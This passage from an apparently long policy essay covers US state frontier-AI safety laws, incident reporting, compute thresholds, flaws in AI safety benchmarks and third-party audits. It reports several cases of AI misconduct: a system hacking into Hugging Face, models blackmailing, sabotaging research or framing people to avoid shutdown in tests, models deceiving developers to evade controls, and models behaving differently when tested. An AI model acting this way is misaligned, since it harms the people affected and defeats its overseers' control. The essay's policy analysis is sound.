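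Some of New York's procedures are stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, on a schedule that a new state office must approve, whereas California lets developers choose any reasonable schedule. But in removing the ban, lawmakers dropped a limit on conduct and kept the duty to describe it, much as the FTC did with use limitation.

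The bans would have been hard to enforce. A court would have had to decide when a risk was unreasonable, a standard much like the one in the FTC's failed order against LabMD. Anthropic itself had struggled to tell whether a model's biological risk was high or low. However, a ban would have let a court hold a developer responsible for a reckless release even if the developer had followed every step in its framework. The Californian law leaves that to other laws, such as negligence law. Plaintiffs have begun to try this route, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control.

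### Penalties for breaking a framework

A safety framework now has much the same legal role that a privacy policy had under the FTC's deception authority, because a company can be penalized for departing from a document it wrote. The state laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

The new laws improve on deception authority because they require large developers to publish a framework, whereas most websites could avoid having a privacy policy. The framework must cover topics such as capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, which should make quiet revisions harder.

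But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. Suppose two developers release models without outside testing. The first promised in its framework that independent experts would test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, while the second wrote that it "may consult external experts where appropriate". The Attorney General could seek a fine only from the first.

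Anthropic chose to separate its legal compliance document from its voluntary policy, and the fines for breaking a framework apply to the one the law requires. The company may therefore face no penalty for missing a more ambitious voluntary goal, though a false statement about that goal could still break the law.

In February 2026, according to Fortune, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court, because only the Attorney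 General can sue for the penalties. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits under their acts, whereas the HEW committee of 1973 had wanted individuals to be able to enforce its code.

The FTC has meanwhile returned to its older powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency was also demanding testimony. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. If the FTC brings a deception case, it will have to compare the companies' safety claims with their conduct, much as it did with GeoCities.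 If it brings an unfairness case, it will have to show substantial injury to consumers.

### What auditors will check in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), no other state requires this. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act.

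The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties to publish and follow a framework and to issue reports on new models. The auditor must also explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The audit covers compliance with procedures, so the auditor does not have to decide whether the models are safe.

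Such an audit could still find serious problems. It could reveal that a company waited ten months between tests when its framework calls for them every six, or that executives approved a release before anyone had finished the risk assessment. But if the company ran weak tests on time, and its framework set no standard for their quality, the auditor could report full compliance.

The scope of the audit therefore depends partly on what the developer has committed to do. If a company commits to reducing a specific risk to a defined level, the auditor can check whether it succeeded, but if it commits only to "considering" the risk, the auditor can check little more than whether a discussion took place. Because detailed commitments expose a developer to more criticism in the published report, the audit could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

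### Incident reports and breach notices

The duty to report a "critical safety incident" resembles breach notification, since an event starts a deadline for the company to tell someone. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

AI incident reports go to a state agency, whereas breach notices go mainly to the people affected. The AI reports are also exempt from public-records laws, so the public will see only yearly summaries without company names, which California must start producing in 2027. Confidential reports may still be useful, since notifying a regulator seemed to help in Kesari's study of breach laws, but the regulator needs staff who can understand them.

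The bigger difference is in what triggers the duty to report. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model, and nobody has yet been harmed. Under the three state laws, this is not in itself a critical safety incident, because the theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". California's breach notification law, by contrast, requires notice even if nobody has misused the stolen data. The European code treats the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days.

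Loss of control also counts only if it causes death or injury. The only category that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has to judge whether it shows such a risk, just as companies judge the likely harm under the weaker breach notification laws.

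An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how much these definitions leave out. OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers then disclosed troubling events of their own (ABC News, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026). SB 53 did not cover the hack, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both Californian bills, called a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Herbosch, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026), says the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act but warns that future ones may not be.

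### Which duties apply below 10^26 operations?

The state laws use the amount of computing that went into a model as a stand-in for how dangerous it is. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists.

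Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the threshold because they were trained with less than 10^26 operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Some of them had advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on statements by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. A commenter replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold.

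If a company has trained at least one model above the threshold, the statutes treat its smaller models as follows:

| Duty | Does it cover a model below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | No; the framework has to cover only frontier models |
| Publish a report when releasing the model | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No; California and Illinois encourage it |
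| Make no misleading statements | Partly; the company may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework |
| Protect whistleblowers who warn of catastrophic danger | Yes in California; not under the Illinois act, unless a frontier model is involved; New York's act has no such section |

A company that has never trained a model above the threshold has none of these duties, even if its models are highly capable. The definition also does not mention the computing used by a larger model whose answers train a smaller one.

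California's whistleblower protection still applies to models below the law's compute threshold because the legislature wrote that part of the law for "foundation models" in general. An Anthropic employee who assesses safety risks can therefore warn the Attorney General about a smaller Claude model, even though SB 53 does not require the company to publish anything about that model's risks, which Anthropic does voluntarily. Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 operations still covers some models that fall below California's. The AI Office can also add a dangerous model below its threshold or exempt a harmless one above it, which gives companies less certainty but makes the rule less likely to become outdated.

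It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a model meets the threshold, because AI companies usually keep their training figures secret. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Claude needed. They could therefore have assumed that SB 53 covered a model when it did not. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the threshold every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether people outside the company can verify it. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to enact them.

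McCandlish argued that the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, and said that Anthropic had been proposing since June to lower it to 10^25. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thought Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. But lowering the threshold alone might not have made the hack reportable. The duty to report applies only if a model above the threshold causes death, injury or a disaster on the scale set by the law, or deceives its developer in a dangerous way.

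Any fixed limit on computing will also lose its meaning as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year as the year before to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. Kaplan discusses another measure, based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits for this measure and not cross one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. The measure assesses the model more directly, but it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

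### Who shaped the laws?

Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the Californian law, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). But the law's final text relies heavily on what the largest developers were already doing. In its findings, the legislature described publishing safety frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily. A developer can also satisfy the duty to report on a new model by including the required information in the model's system card.

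This closely resembles Edelman's legal endogeneity. Karnofsky has said that regulation can more easily require what developers already do, and he sees this as a benefit of voluntary commitments. For the same reason, a practice that no company has adopted, or that companies have dropped, is less likely to become law. Anthropic's first policy required a pause if safeguards fell behind, but none of the state laws requires this of developers.

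Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety practices such as evaluations and alignment techniques can also influence the law, by directing regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. The state laws fit this argument because developers choose their own thresholds and tests. But the laws would look the same if lawmakers had sensibly copied the only practices anyone had tried. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to know which stricter rules lawmakers considered and why they dropped them.

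OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, it later endorsed a set of similar state laws as the foundation for a de facto national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and, after the legislature made some of them, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It supported SB 53. Both companies were thus more comfortable with disclosure than with SB 1047, though OpenAI may have cared as much about having similar rules in every state as about their content.

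Industry did not get everything it might have wanted. Illinois added audits to the shared model despite what Levi and colleagues describe as strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws on AI developers. Anthropic's proposal for a lower threshold would also increase the company's own duties.

Anthropic was more cautious in Washington. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws because the wording was not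 precise enough.

### Disclosure first, and the federal bills

There is a good case for starting with disclosure. Lawmakers who do not yet know which safeguards work may do better to collect evidence than to set a standard that soon becomes outdated. California's legislature found that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or complete enough, and it presented mandatory reporting as a way to give the government timely information. A disclosure law also makes a company put its plans in writing, so employees, journalists and rivals can notice when it departs from them. The legislature acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it did not require that care.

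The argument depends on someone using the evidence to improve the rules. California's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, so the department does not have to assess whether the duties work. New York and Illinois do better, because their agencies must include any recommended changes to the law in their yearly reports. Privacy notices show the danger of leaving improvements until later, since Congress never passed the general law that the FTC requested in 2000.

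Members of Congress have now proposed to go further than the states. By 4 December 2026 they had put forward three major proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Beyond that they differ considerably:

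- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

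Under these proposals, a regulator could stop a release even if the developer had followed its own framework. But the regulator would rely largely on evaluations to tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

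## Do AI safety evaluations measure safety or what is easy to test?

A regulator can use an evaluation to judge whether a model is dangerous only if the evaluation measures danger. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a score supports claims about the thing the test is named for. They developed the idea for tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and safety is similar. The FTC's website surveys had low construct validity as a measure of privacy, because the staff scored what companies wrote about personal data and could rarely see what the companies did with it.

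### From "this model is safe" to a pass mark

Nobody can test whether a model is safe in general, so evaluators replace that claim with narrower ones until they reach something a computer can score. The table follows one such chain, for the risk that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon. (The test and its pass mark are made up.)

| Step | What evaluators look at | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
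| Claim | The model is safe | – |
| Harm | A novice uses it to make a biological weapon | All other harms, such as fraud or bad advice to someone in distress |
| Capability | The model knows enough virology to help | Whether the novice has the skill and materials, and whether safeguards would block the answers |
| Task set | 300 multiple-choice questions | Laboratory work, follow-up questions and anything the question writers did not think of |
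| Score | 62% correct | Which questions the model got wrong, and how much they matter |
| Cut-off | Below 70%, so no extra safeguards | How close the score was, and how much it would vary in a second run |

Each step makes the question easier to answer, but someone who hears only that the model passed may take the result as support for the claim in the first row. Evaluators do favor tasks with fixed answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied how much AI helps beginners with biology on a computer, and five of its eight sets of tasks were multiple choice.

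A score also leaves out how often a situation arises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Because requests for sexual content are much more common, the formula gives about one answered request in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper's own table gives a lower figure for sexual content than the formula produces.) The adjusted figure still does not account for severity, and one harmful answer about suicide may matter more than hundreds of sexual ones.

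### What reviewers found in the benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. The review covered tests of ability as well as safety and left out tests that companies had not published at these conferences, so it gives little evidence about the tests developers run before a release.

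Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% tested only risks that researchers already knew about, typically with fixed prompts, and 79% reduced the result to a pass or failure rate. In 68%, the model gave only one reply. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for where the levels were divided. Yu and colleagues warn that their counts are indicative, but the imbalance is too large for a few misclassified benchmarks to explain.

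Bean and colleagues responded with a checklist. They do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they ask researchers to explain in an appendix any item they skip. Readers can then judge those reasons, which makes this checklist harder to turn into a formality.

### Safety scores and general ability

A test may also measure how capable a model is instead of how safe it is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked for this in three steps:

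1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. For each safety benchmark, they compared the models' ranking on safety with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship and −100% means the reverse order.

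| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
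| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. A company could therefore raise its score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The scores may still be accurate, since a model that recognises moral norms more often does know more about them. But such a score cannot show that the company's safety work achieved anything beyond what greater capability alone would have achieved. A low correlation with general ability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, either.

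Small choices in scoring can determine whether a safety test mainly measures accuracy. Researchers often use the Brier score to check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The formula adds the error in the model's confidence to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, and across language models the score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure of the confidence error alone had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

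Later research has focused on agents, models that use tools and take actions, and the results conflict. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models generally behaved more safely when operating a computer. *SABER* (2026) found that newer or stronger coding agents could do more harm. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a harm rate of 79.6%, compared with 72.4% for the older DeepSeek-V3, which more often failed to find any way to do the task. Part of the conflict may arise because LPS-Bench excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, while in SABER an agent can avoid doing harm by failing at the task.

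*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic flaw in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its labels would be correct because 52.7% of the test records are unsafe. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

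Different agent benchmarks also rank the same models differently. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models and found that Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so this small model may have scored well partly because it lacked the ability to complete the tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.10 between four benchmarks' rankings of 12 models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

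The benchmarks can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they test different behaviour. But if a law required developers to pass "a recognised safety benchmark" without specifying which, each developer could choose the one that suited its model.

### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score by training a model on cases like those in the test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour out of its own models. The researchers tried different training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged the results of three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

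| Training data | Amount, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI does not misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

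Training on scenarios like the tests nearly eliminated the measured misbehaviour but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. Training on examples in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma, but took no action itself, worked as well on the tests even though the examples were much less like them. It also produced the best result on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

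Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released, fits the pattern. It was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Anthropic also changed other parts of the training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. All of this work comes from Anthropic, using its own models and audits. The audits are also tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

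These findings matter for any criterion published in advance in a law or safety framework. The rule against storing card security codes works just as well when every shop knows it, because deleting the code is itself the protection. But an evaluation only samples a model's behaviour, so a developer that trains on similar cases can pass it and leave the rest of the behaviour much as it was. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since the developer may be fixing failures that the test revealed, or the questions may have entered its training data by accident. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

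A regulator could publish the aim and the general type of test but keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly. Developers would then lose some of the predictability that makes precise rules attractive.

### The biological-weapons threshold

Even a developer that wants a clear answer from its safety evaluations may not get one. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required the ASL-3 safeguards if a model had reached the biological-weapons threshold, or if the company could not yet show that the model was well below that threshold. Anthropic activated the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without determining whether the model needed them, and the question was still open nine months later.

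Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, but a model that correctly answers questions about viruses may not be able to guide a beginner through growing one. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

Even a direct test can settle little. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in producing a virus, some with help from AI models and the rest with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that, within the margin of error, AI could have cut the success rate by as much as three-quarters or multiplied it by as much as 2.6. Among those who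 stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others, so the models may have helped with part of the work.

The quick tests gave clear scores but were only distantly related to the harm. The laboratory trials were more closely related to it, but they were slow and imprecise. The old policy required safeguards when there was doubt, so Anthropic could act without a conclusive test. Persuading others to act was harder, and Anthropic says its case for industry-wide measures was weak because it was itself uncertain.

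Companies have also used the immaturity of evaluations to argue against strict laws. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, quoted by Yew and Judge, Anthropic called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". That is a fair argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but it does not justify letting the developer set the standard in the meantime.

### Which harms do evaluations seldom cover?

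The benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review mostly covered familiar problems such as bias, offensive language and jailbreaks. Only five tested for problems that researchers had documented elsewhere but rarely treated as safety issues, such as a model failing in unfamiliar conditions or doing more harm to vulnerable groups. Just two were designed to find risks that nobody had anticipated.

Li and colleagues found that agent benchmarks test for outside threats, such as malicious users, much more than for problems that arise within the agent. For example, an agent that runs out of memory may summarise its earlier instructions and lose the instruction to ask before acting. A test built around attacks would miss this problem because no attacker is involved.

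*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights in everyday life, scores social harm separately from physical harm. Social harm was the weakest of six scores for 11 of the 15 models. Greater ability did not help much. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly worse on average for avoiding harm.

Tests of a model also leave out how many people use it. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times greater, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such advice and does not count actual cases of harm.

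Governments have narrowed their stated priorities too. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

It is less clear that the new names changed the tests. The results the British institute published in May 2024, well before the change, already concentrated on chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and jailbreaks. A proper comparison would require full lists of what each institute tested before and after, and neither publishes everything it does. Ease of testing also doesn't explain the new priorities well, because researchers have had benchmarks for bias for years, while the danger from biological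 weapons is among the hardest to measure. Politics is a likelier cause. Anthropic observed in 2026 that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

### What narrow tests are good for

Anyone can repeat a narrow test on a new model and see what has changed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Unsafe behaviour fell in five families and rose in four, including increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. A customer who assumed that the latest version was the safest would have been wrong about those four families, and a company's general statement of commitment to safety would not have revealed the increase.

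Narrow tests can also support narrow claims. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to do well on a separate jailbreak test. The correlation was 0.72, with a wide margin of error (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so a good AgentHarm score is some evidence that a model will refuse such requests elsewhere, but not that it is safe in other ways.

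Tests and thresholds have also led to real safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing its ASL-3 safeguards before any model required them, because it expected a coming model to reach the threshold. It built automated filters that check prompts and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to model weights. Some other companies have since introduced similar filters. Anthropic's filters deliberately cover a small area, mainly extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they protect much more strongly there than a general promise to be careful would.

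Researchers can also fix a bad test once they know its flaws. For R-Judge, Wang and colleagues suggest reporting results for safe and unsafe records separately. They also averaged the accuracy on the two kinds of record, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores only 0.5, the same as guessing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that several of the most cited agent benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent checks, and takes this as a sign of a maturing field. Those corrections were possible because outsiders could examine the benchmarks, but outsiders often cannot examine the tests a company runs privately before a release.

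## Can outside auditors judge safety rather than paperwork?

A company can let an outside auditor see tests that it keeps from the public, but what the auditor finds depends on the job they are given. Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. An auditor could be asked to do any of three things:

| Job | Question for the auditor | What the auditor needs |
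|---|---|---|
| Check documents | Is there a test report for this model? | The company's website or its files |
| Check procedures | Did staff run the promised tests before release? | Internal records, logs and interviews with staff |
| Judge the risk | Could the model help someone make a weapon, and would the safeguards stop it? | The model, its training history, the company's monitoring systems and the skill to design new tests |

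A developer can pass one of these checks and fail another. A complete report may describe tests that nobody ran, and staff may have run every promised test on time even though the tests were too easy. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will mainly check procedures.

Auditors need more than access to a finished model to judge its risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, or behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors its models and how it responds to warnings.

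### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has already tried mandatory audits of AI systems. In July 2023 it became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and gender bias every year. The employer must publish the audit and post a notice with the job listing.

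The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. But the law does not require the employer to act on a disparity, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. The employer could publish the 0.6, keep using the tool and still comply.

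The city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision. The two approaches can produce different results, since a manager may overrule the software more often for some applicants than for others.

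For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but this did not show that the rest had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. If an employer had published no audit, the students could not tell from its website whether it used no such software, had decided in good faith that its software fell outside the definition, or was breaking the law.

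The city's own inspectors did not do much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's reviews and its handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

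The gap between one and 17 suggests that careless checking was part of the problem, and the city can fix that. But the city would still need to know which software each employer uses and how managers use it, which it cannot learn from any website. Applicants are in a weaker position than the inspectors. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of a study the group conducted with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits and notices.

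Better enforcement would produce more published ratios, but nobody would have to decide whether a ratio of 0.6 was acceptable. The state laws on frontier AI have a similar gap.

### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. It distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough to control the risk.

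A compliance review could still improve safety. Staff may take more care if they expect a review, and may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. Competitors could also benefit from reliable evidence of a developer's safeguards, since several developers now take their rivals' safeguards into account when they set their own.

The proposal covers a wide range of possible reviews, from "minimalist" to "comprehensive":

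| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with experts in the field |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems |
| Method | Apply the framework as written | Turn the framework into a detailed set of controls and check each one |
| Published result | That a review took place | A summary report |
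| If the company has not complied | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would give outsiders little more than a privacy seal did. A developer could announce that a well-known firm had reviewed its framework without revealing what the firm found. The firm's reputation is not much of a guarantee, either. The Big Four firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found Facebook's privacy controls effective after Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

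The comprehensive version is much stronger, but its method could narrow the framework to what a reviewer can easily check. Suppose a developer promises to draw out a model's full ability when testing it. A reviewer who needs a control to check might turn this into a requirement for a signed test report, which is easier to confirm than the quality of the test. Homewood and colleagues list the difficulty of measuring compliance among the practical obstacles to such reviews.

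Reviews also take money and staff time, perhaps more than smaller developers can spare, and they create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can reduce these risks by logging every file a reviewer opens or by keeping documents in a supervised room. A misleadingly favourable result is harder to guard against, and it could falsely reassure the public.

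### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more ambitious audits, in which auditors with deep access to private information would verify developers' safety claims and evaluate their systems and practices. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use and how executives make safety decisions.

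The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly assess a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

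These levels do not grade safety. A company could undergo an AAL-2 audit that found its models dangerous, and a customer who saw only "AAL-2" on a website might easily mistake the label for a safety grade.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and they propose several safeguards:

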